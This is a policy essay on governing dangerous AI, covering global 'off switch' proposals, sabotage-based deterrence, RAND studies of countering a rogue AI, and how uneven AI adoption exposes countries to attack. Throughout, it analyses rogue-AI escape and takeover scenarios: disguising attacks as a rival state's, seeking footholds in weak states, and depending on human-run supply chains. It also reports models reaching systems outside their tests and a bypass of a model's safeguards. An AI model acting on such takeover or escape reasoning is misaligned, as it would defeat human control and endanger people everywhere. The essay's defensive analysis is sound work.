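Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want governments to prepare for that emergency. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), they call for an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to halt all dangerous AI development and use worldwide, for decades if necessary. The US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states might decide when to use it. Barnett and Scher want governments to use the switch eventually, but they argue that people who disagree should still want the option, since the same monitoring would help against terrorists who misuse AI.

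Barnett and Scher describe a halt in three stages. Governments would first deal with any immediate emergency, such as a model that had copied itself out of its developer's servers. They would then pause AI development for months or years while negotiators settled what to ban, how inspectors would check compliance and what would happen to violators. Finally, a moratorium would last until researchers understood AI well enough to continue safely. The United States might pause alone at first and use its lead to negotiate, but Barnett and Scher don't think that would be stable for long.

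The distribution of AI chips gives a rough idea of how long a pause in the United States would delay AI development. If the world's AI computing power has grown about 2.5-fold a year, China's 10% share is roughly what the whole world had two and a half years ago. If China joined the pause, the other countries' 18% would still equal the world total of a little under two years ago. That overstates what those countries could do, because their chips are scattered and many belong to American companies that Washington could order to stop. Even so, a halt in one country seems more likely to delay AI development than to stop it.

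Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, object that a treaty without verification would be "toothless", because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. One precedent that Barnett and Scher mention, the Biological Weapons Convention, supports this objection. It has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after signing it. Their other example, the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals, worked much better, but those chemicals had substitutes. Barnett and Scher admit that AI is more useful than anything governments have banned before, and that a data centre doing something dangerous may look much like one doing something harmless.

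Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. A hundred thousand H100 chips with their cooling need well over 100 megawatts, about as much as the entire grid of some of the poorest countries. A developer trying to evade a halt would therefore find it harder to hide in a country that had barely adopted AI than in one with so many data centres that another would not stand out. Detection gets harder as the cost of a given capability falls and open-weight models spread. Barnett and Scher list as an unanswered question how far this spread would have to go to make an off switch infeasible.

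The other worry is who would order a halt. Barnett and Scher rate their proposal as low risk for loss of control, misuse and war, but medium risk for locking in a bad political order. They think a treaty with the same rules for every member would be much safer than a halt imposed by one country after winning the race. A later MIRI draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would leave today's safe applications available, so a clinic in Zambia could keep using its chatbot.

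That clinic would depend on other countries' goodwill with or without a treaty. States can govern AI through its hardware only if they have the hardware. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, examines this limitation across the world. A government with no data centres could agree to a halt, but it couldn't start or stop one. It also couldn't prevent the countries with data centres from keeping AI to themselves. Washington showed how easily that can happen when it cut off Claude Fable 5. A group that seized power in Washington would gain the same ability to cut other countries off, along with nearly three-quarters of the chips.

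### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think governments may deter one another from dangerous AI projects without a treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If a rival's project seemed likely to dominate everyone else or escape control, other powers would sabotage it. Expecting this, no government would start one. The attacks would begin with covert sabotage and could escalate to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang stress that they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks. To make it more stable, they suggest better communication between the United States and China. As AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* notes, they also suggest putting data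 centres in rural areas, where a strike wouldn't kill civilians.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that this kind of deterrence would fail because nobody could tell when a country had crossed the threshold for an attack. Hendrycks has suggested that the threshold could be thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. A company can approach that point gradually, and a foreign government would have to rely on spies to track its progress. Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research, and it is hard to say what share should trigger an attack or how the Chinese government would know that Anthropic had reached it.

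MIRI also doubts that sabotage would stop a project. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can return to the last good one. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have hit. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI's analyst had seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both countries down but never halted either. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI companies learned to defend themselves against hacking, only the threat of missiles would be left, which would be dangerously unstable.

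Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to such critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into permanent dominance. They argue that states would be tempted to sabotage rivals anyway, so governments may as well make the situation safer. MIRI agrees that superpowers wouldn't stay passive, but would set the threshold for sabotage much earlier, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of chips, which satellites can see. Such deterrence would be close to an off switch that a few powers enforced by threats.

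### An AI that has already spread

These plans work best while the AI is still in data centres that people know about. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the United States could do on short notice if an AI had copied itself around the world and threatened human survival. It considers only actions with global reach, which excludes cutting the power to a data centre.

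Shutting down the internet sounds like the obvious response, and Vermeer examines three ways to do it:

- **Routing.** Networks use a system called the Border Gateway Protocol to tell one another which addresses they can reach. If the large companies that form the internet's backbone all withdrew their announcements at once, nearly everything would become unreachable. But most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and automatic systems might reverse the change.
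- **Names.** The domain name system turns the name of a website into a numerical address. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. If all 13 stopped, most lookups would fail after about a day, when stored copies expired. An AI could keep the numbers and carry on.
- **Physical connections.** Submarine cables carry more than 99% of the traffic between continents, but there are more than 600 of them, including planned ones, and over 1,000 exchange points where networks meet. Closing the largest 10 to 20 exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Private links and satellites would still carry some.

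Vermeer considers it impossible to physically disconnect the whole internet quickly enough to be useful. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to hunt down the remaining copies without the internet. Hospitals, banks, power companies and armed forces, which depend on the internet, would lose it too. An AI that could already run without people might cope with the outage better than people would.

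Real outages suggest that regions can stay connected even when several cables break. In early 2024, a ship sinking after a Houthi attack probably dragged its anchor across several Red Sea cables. Companies had to reroute about a quarter of the traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East, and the war delayed repairs for months, but the regions stayed connected. When more Red Sea cables broke in September 2025, people in India, Pakistan and the Gulf mostly noticed slower connections.

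Tonga had only one international cable. When a volcanic eruption broke it in January 2022, about 100,000 people had to share a few satellite links for five weeks until a ship repaired the cable. The cable between Tonga's islands took about a year and a half to repair.

Some governments can cut their countries off from the internet within hours. The Taliban shut down nearly all internet and phone services in Afghanistan for about two days in September 2025, which disrupted flights and banks. Iran cut most of its people off from the global internet during mass protests in January 2026, though some got through with smuggled Starlink satellite terminals. This is easiest where the state controls the few gateways that carry all traffic. A shutdown could protect such a country from an attack over the network, at least for as long as its people could bear the disruption. But Afghanistan and Tonga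 have almost none of the hardware an advanced AI runs on, so disconnecting them would leave the AI with nearly all the hardware it had before. The United States, where most of that hardware is, has thousands of separate networks and no single gateway to close.

The other responses Vermeer examines are more drastic. A nuclear weapon exploding high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse that can destroy electronics. The pulse is strong enough to do this reliably over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take:

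150 million km² × 10% ÷ 100,000 km² = 150 explosions

Even then, a windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse tenfold, and many data centres are built much like that. The pulse could do more damage to the people fighting the AI than to the AI, because the power grid would probably suffer more than the computers and other nuclear powers might retaliate against what looked like a first strike.

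Vermeer's last option is to use other AI against the rogue one. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power it needed, while "hunter/killer AI" would find and delete its copies. He thinks this is more likely to work than the other two options, partly because the defenders could give their AI whole data centres while the rogue one would have to steal its hardware. But an AI with enough freedom to defeat a rogue one might be hard to control afterwards, and nobody has built one. He concludes that none of the three options is reliable, and that governments should agree on a joint response before they need it.

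### RAND's exercise

Governments would also have to work out that an AI was responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, an exercise that RAND ran four times in 2025 with 11 to 14 people each time. The participants, who included analysts and current and former American officials, played senior members of the National Security Council advising the president.

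Each two-hour session had two turns. In the first, a cyberattack hit driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was behind them. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that the attackers were AI agents that no one controlled. The agents had spread around the world and begun to take over factories, and nobody knew their goals.

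The players' preferred response depended almost entirely on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to mobilise forces around Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the AI spread further. They couldn't prepare to fight China and ask for its help at the same time, so an AI would gain a great deal by making its attacks look like another country's.

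The players found a few steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. They were less confident that the government could carry them out. It didn't know which machines were vulnerable and had no quick way to shut them down. Many robots came from abroad, so it would need help from foreign manufacturers. Some players thought machines should have physical off switches, since an attacker could disable a software switch.

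Four sessions with American players can't predict what a real president would do, and the players only discussed their plans without testing them. The disagreement over China is still informative because it came from people who have held such jobs. It also suggests that an off switch that needs Washington and Beijing to cooperate might fail when they had most reason to use it.

### What an AI needs from people

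An AI that took over would depend on the same chokepoints. Its data centres would need electricity, and most power stations need fuel deliveries and operators. Backup generators usually have enough fuel for a day or two. Solar panels and batteries could run a site for much longer, but somebody would still have to replace pumps, cables and burnt-out chips. New chips would be the hardest to obtain, because a factory like TSMC's needs very pure chemicals and gases, thousands of skilled workers, and spare parts and engineers from ASML. If an AI could get no new chips and a tenth of its remaining ones failed every year, it would have about a third of them left after ten years, assuming it could keep the power on.

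An AI would therefore be foolish to kill everyone before it had machines that could do this work. Estimates of when it might have them range from about 2030, in *AI 2027*, to Lee's median of fifty years. Much of the disagreement is about how fast robots will improve and how quickly AI could simplify a supply chain that now runs through dozens of countries. The AI might not need to copy the whole chain, since older, cruder chips would be easier to make and might be enough to keep it running.

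As long as an AI needs human workers, they could in principle defeat it by refusing to work. But they would have to know they were working for it, and a power engineer in Virginia might receive the same salary from the same company after a takeover as before. The AI could also threaten the people it needed, or pay them well. Depending on people would give the AI a reason to keep some of them alive, but it could still rule them.

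This also doesn't protect everyone equally. TSMC and ASML together employ well under 200,000 people, and the whole chip industry, including its suppliers, employs a tiny share of the world's workers, mostly in East Asia, Europe and the United States. An AI would need those workers, along with the people who ran its power stations and mined its copper. It would have much less use for a farmer in Burundi, who has no part in making or running its hardware and so couldn't hinder it by refusing to work.

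## How partial adoption exposes countries

Most countries are more connected than rural Burundi but less able to defend their networks than the United States. In most of these, banks, ministries and hospitals are online but have little money or staff for security. An attacker on another continent can reach them over the internet, so these countries may be in more danger than those with hardly any computers.

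In 2016, Bangladesh's central bank was connected to SWIFT, the system banks use to send one another payment orders, but a police investigator said it had no firewall and used second-hand network switches that cost about $10. Hackers ordered transfers of $951 million from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and stole $81 million. They couldn't have done this to a bank that sent its orders on paper.

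### Slow repair

When someone finds a flaw in widely used software, its developers publish a fix, which every organisation that uses the software then has to install. An organisation is exposed if attackers learn to use the flaw first:

days exposed = days to install the fix − days attackers need

Suppose attackers need 20 days after a fix is released to exploit the flaw it repairs. An office that takes 60 days to install the fix is exposed for 40 days, and one that takes 10 isn't exposed at all. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 2 days, the slow office is exposed for 58 days and the faster one for 8. Faster attackers therefore prolong the danger for the slowest countries and also endanger countries whose defences used to be just fast enough.

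The largest recent test of repair speed was PHP2Shell, a pair of critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that most websites use. EconoTimes' *Bitsight Finds China Patched Fewer PHP Hosts Than the U.S* (2026) reports that the security firm Calif found one of them with an OpenAI model. Developers had recognised an underlying problem in 2024, but technical trade-offs and a shortage of specialists delayed a fix until 21 October 2026. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to exploit the flaws to 17 October, so for four days even the fastest administrators had no official fix to install.

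A week after the release, the security company Bitsight rechecked 9.47 million servers that had been running vulnerable versions of PHP and found the fix on 33.5% of them. The figure was 68.6% for supported versions and 6.4% for older ones, which implies that more than half of the servers ran software too old to get an official fix.

Richer countries did not always make repairs faster. In *한국 PHP 보안패치율 세계 181위*, the South Korean journalist 서 (2026) compared countries' repair rates using scans by the security company Censys. By 27 October, administrators had fixed 31.6% of the affected services in Germany, 30.2% in Britain and 23.6% in the United States, but only 4.5% in China, 3.9% in South Korea and 2.3% in Hong Kong. South Korea ranked 181st of 233 countries and territories.

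Old software can't fully explain the slowest rates, since Bitsight's figure for China, 3.8%, was below even the worldwide rate for unsupported versions. Hosting arrangements may matter more, because Bitsight found faster updates where a hosting company managed PHP for its customers. A poor country that rents its web hosting from a competent foreign company could be safer than a rich one where thousands of small firms run their own servers. The rates probably understate repairs. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* counts a service as patched when a scan finds it on a fixed version, but some suppliers repair old versions without moving customers to a new one.

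The attacks did less damage than many people feared. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reports millions of attempts by 22 October, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. Attackers succeeded later that month, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Countries that were slow to install the fixes were lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit, because nearly 30 million servers were still unpatched two weeks after the fixes came out, according to Kaspersky's *PHP2Shell* (2026).

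More security fixes are coming, because AI finds software flaws quickly. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. A ministry with two administrators has to work through many of the same fixes as a company with hundreds of administrators.

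The usual comparison of countries' cyberdefences is the International Telecommunication Union's Global Cybersecurity Index. Its 2024 edition sorted 194 countries into five tiers by their laws, technical bodies, national organisations, training and international cooperation. The top tier had 46 countries, including Kenya, Rwanda, Bangladesh and South Korea. Two years later, South Korea was among the slowest to fix PHP. The index measures whether a government has set up the institutions for defence, but gives much less information about whether, for example, a local clinic has updated its server.

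In one bad case, the criminal gang Conti broke into Costa Rica's finance ministry in April 2022 and then into other public bodies, nearly 30 in all. The gang used ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until the organisation pays, and demanded $10 million. The government refused. Rodrigo Chaves declared a national emergency on 8 May, the day he became president. The tax and customs systems stayed down until June, which by one estimate cost businesses $30 million a day. On 31 May, six weeks after the first attack, another gang attacked the public health service, and hospitals went back to paper records.

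### What a break-in costs

Conti had dozens of people on its payroll, but an attacker with a good enough model may need far fewer. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes tests of OpenAI models on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network. The network has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it completed.

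*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives median costs of $168 for the newer model and $429 for the older one. The newer model's median time was 15.4 hours. In April, Claude Mythos Preview was the best model on an easier, weakly defended network, getting all the way through in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the AI Security Institute.

The institute had switched off the models' safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network either, and that a setup error gave the models a head start. Nobody knows how often they would have succeeded without that head start.

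The test had no security team, so it is a poor guide to a large bank, which pays people to watch its network all night, but a better one to a provincial hospital or a small ministry, where often nobody is watching. Safeguards matter for now because the public versions of these models have them, but people who download an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. The AI Security Institute found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in cyber tests in 2025, and that the gap had narrowed by early 2026. It warns that open-weight models may not match the frontier's jumps since then. If they do, anyone with enough hardware could have something like GPT-6.2 Astra, without safeguards, some time in 2027.

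At $168 each, attempts on a thousand such networks would cost $168,000, or less than 2% of what Conti demanded from Costa Rica. Many would fail on networks that someone was monitoring, but at that price an attacker can afford to fail often. Small, poor targets that once weren't worth a skilled hacker's time could become worth attacking.

So far, criminals have mostly used AI for less impressive work. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that officials had not yet seen attacks rise in step with the number of newly found flaws. By late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers used cheap open models or illegally resold access, and none of the weaknesses they exploited was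 new. Basic maintenance would have stopped many of the attacks, so they mainly threaten places that can't keep up with it.

### Slow replacement

Some security weaknesses take more than a software update to fix. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography keeps messages secret and lets a computer check that a payment order or a software update is genuine. The companies said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses don't affect the newer American standards, which mathematicians designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to finish moving to those standards in the first half of 2027.

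Few others will be so quick. Before the announcement, Britain planned to finish its own move by 2035. If the leading companies finish in mid-2027 and a government takes until 2035, the government's last old systems will be exposed for about eight years longer than the companies'. For a country ten years behind Britain, the difference would be about eighteen years.

That calculation doesn't apply to everything. A phone in Lusaka can get a new version of a browser or messaging app on the same day as one in London, and the better cryptography comes with it. The long delays are in equipment that governments and companies buy once and keep, such as identity cards, payment terminals and electricity meters.

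In 2017, Estonia had to fix about 760,000 identity cards after researchers found that their chip produced weak cryptographic keys. Estonians use the cards to sign contracts and see their medical records. The government suspended the affected certificates about two months after the researchers' warning, and cardholders could renew them online. This was possible because the chip already supported a second, secure cryptographic method and most people had a computer. A country that had bought the cheapest cards might have to issue millions of new ones.

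Mobile networks are a slower example. Researchers showed in 2009 that they could break the encryption on many second-generation networks. The American operator AT&T closed its second-generation network at the start of 2017, but many African operators still run theirs, partly because customers with basic phones use them to send money.

Governments also know different amounts about the new weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government first, and it briefed Britain. The companies have not said publicly which algorithms are affected. Secrecy makes sense while attackers could use the details, but a finance ministry that hasn't been briefed can't tell which of its systems to replace first, so it has to replace everything or guess. Attackers can record its encrypted messages today and read them later if a practical attack appears.

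### Who gets defensive AI

Models that can break into a network can also help its owner find the flaws first. In 2026, access to the best of these models depended heavily on nationality. The Business Times' *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos* (2026) reports that a US order in June barred every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic believed officials acted because someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

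*Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers kept an older preview version after the US order, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, which specialises in protecting industrial equipment. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost its access. Two weeks after the order, the US government let Anthropic supply Mythos to some "trusted" American firms again, as the South China Morning Post reported in *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026).

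Security experts objected within days. Their main complaint, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, was that the limits put defenders at a disadvantage. Attackers can use stolen access or a slightly weaker open model, while a hospital's security team has to obey the law. But the order had a reason, since wider access would have helped some attackers too if people could get round the safeguards.

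ENISA works for 27 mostly rich countries that have a lot of influence with the US government, so an agency in Zambia or Cambodia is unlikely to get better treatment.

How much a country is exposed by lacking access to restricted models depends on whose software it uses. When an American company uses such a model to find a flaw in PHP or Linux, almost everyone gains because the fix is free to all. But American companies are unlikely to check a tax system that a local contractor wrote for another country's government, so countries without access are most exposed in the systems only they use. They also need people to act on what a model finds, since Calif's discovery did not protect servers whose owners never installed the fix.

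David Chismon, the British agency's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that even defenders who have AI can't yet use it as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses very little if its AI crashes a server by mistake, but the same mistake by a defender's AI in a hospital causes the kind of disruption the defender was trying to prevent. A country with experienced engineers can let an AI repair some systems and watch what it does. A country without them has to either trust the AI blindly or not use it.

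### The same supplier for everyone

Many countries will get their AI, and much of their protection, from a few foreign companies. This may well be sensible, since a large supplier can usually repair its product faster than a small ministry could. But a single mistake by the supplier can affect all its customers at once.

In July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within about an hour and a half, but technicians still had to restart many of the computers by hand. China had little trouble, because few organisations there used the product.

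Attackers can also get in through a supplier. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates to an American company's network software. Up to 18,000 customers installed the updates, although the attackers spied on only a small fraction of them. The customers had followed security advice by keeping their software up to date.

Suppose 20 countries run their benefit systems on AI, and each supplier has a 5% chance of a serious failure in any year. On average, one country a year has a failure whether they use 20 suppliers or share one. But the chance that all 20 countries have a failure in the same year is 5% with a shared supplier and practically zero with 20 independent ones. Costa Rica got help from the United States, Spain and others, which could spare people because they weren't dealing with the same emergency. If a shared model fails everywhere,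 countries may have no people to spare for each other.

A model can also fail in ways that are harder to notice than a computer crash, because the service keeps running. It may begin to reject valid claims, for example, or someone may have tampered with it to favour certain people. Staff in countries that use little AI seem more likely to hand whole tasks over to it, so they may take longer to detect such failures.

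The worldwide withdrawal of Anthropic's Mythos-class models after the June order was a political version of the same problem (iTnews, *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally*). A ministry that had built a service on Fable 5 would have lost that service through no fault of its own, with no one to appeal to.

The RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) offers a more hopeful view of latecomers. Jackson argues that damaging AI accidents may become routine because companies are adding AI to systems that were already complex and had little slack. Countries that adopt AI later but manage those accidents better could overtake the pioneers. Jackson's scenarios are hypothetical and assume that the late country uses its time to prepare. A country that simply rents the pioneers' model five years later would face the same kinds of accidents with fewer engineers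 to deal with them.

### Footholds and hosts for a rogue AI

An AI that had escaped its developer's control might look for the same weak networks that criminals do. This has become more plausible. Martin reports that during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the tests, in most cases by basic means.

An AI attempting a takeover could use computers in a weakly defended country as footholds or as hosts. A foothold lets it reach other computers, keep files or handle money, and almost any server will do. A host has to run the AI itself, which takes far more hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, about the size of the largest open-weight models, takes up 500 gigabytes even at half a byte per parameter. An ordinary office computer has perhaps 16 gigabytes of memory, so holding one copy would take more than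 30 of them. If they were connected by a slow network, the model would run too slowly to be much use.

Most poor countries have unreliable electricity and very few of the specialised chips that a rogue AI would need to run well. Nigeria's national grid, for example, collapsed about a dozen times in 2024. A data centre there can run on diesel, but regular fuel deliveries cost money and attract attention. The most useful hosts for a rogue AI might be countries that have recently built large data centres but can't yet inspect what runs in them.

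Besides hardware, a weak state could offer a place where nobody enforces the law. Human criminals already use such places in South-East Asia to run online fraud. In 2023 the United Nations human rights office cited estimates that gangs were holding at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia, and forcing many of them to defraud people around the world online. The gangs' compounds in Myanmar are in areas that the government doesn't control, where local armed groups protect them.

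Thailand cut off electricity, fuel and internet connections to several of these areas in February 2025, but many compounds kept running on generators and satellite terminals. An AI that could pay local protectors might get similar shelter, perhaps as a first step towards the fortified "headquarters" that Karnofsky imagines. But the compounds still depended on outside suppliers, and in October 2025 SpaceX said it had disabled more than 2,500 Starlink terminals near them. An AI based there would need chips as well as satellite links, and fewer companies sell chips. Weak countries therefore look much more useful to an AI as footholds than as places to run its hardware.

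### Paper, cash and hand-operated switches

Old-fashioned systems can also make a country harder to disable. In December 2015 Russian hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine by taking over the grid's control computers. Engineers drove to the substations and restored power by hand within about six hours. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and the staff knew how to use them.

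In 2017, unreliable infrastructure helped the Danish shipping company Maersk recover from a cyberattack. Malware known as NotPetya had wiped almost every copy of the directory that controlled access to the company's network. The journalist Andy Greenberg reported in Wired that one copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected the computer before the malware arrived. The local internet connection was too slow to send the data to Britain, so employees carried it there by plane.

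Costa Rica's customs officers kept some trade moving on paper, but this was slow, and containers piled up. A manual system works as a fallback only if it has forms, trained staff and a recent copy of the records.

Such fallbacks make partial adoption safer, but many poorer countries lack them because they went straight to digital systems, much as they skipped landlines for mobile phones. Kenya has about 1,500 bank branches and more than 300,000 mobile-money agents, who take in and pay out cash for people with an account on their phone. The money that passes through these agents in a year equals about half of the country's output. If the service fails, agents may still have cash but can't check customers' balances, and there are too few bank branches to take over.

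Kenya experienced this on a small scale in July 2023, when hackers overloaded eCitizen, the website for more than 5,000 government services. People couldn't apply for passports or online visas, and some had trouble paying by phone for shopping and electricity. The government could let visitors get their visas on arrival instead because border officers were still in place and had the authority to decide, but nobody at the electricity company could make a similar exception for households whose prepaid meters had run out.

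Digital identity creates a similar dependence. More than 1.3 billion people have a number in Aadhaar, India's identity system, and many of them give a fingerprint to collect subsidised food. If the system stopped, a shopkeeper with a printed list of recipients could still hand out the grain. If the government had stopped maintaining that list, the shopkeeper would have to turn people away or give food to anyone who asked.

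Governments can also remove a fallback themselves. When Nigeria, whose economy relied largely on cash, replaced its banknotes in the winter of 2022–23, it took in old notes much faster than it issued new ones, and the value of cash in circulation fell by about 70% in four months. People turned to bank transfers, which often failed under the load, and some traders had to let food rot because customers couldn't pay for it. An attack that disabled Nigeria's payment networks in February 2023 would have left many people with no way to pay, whereas a year earlier most of them could have used cash.
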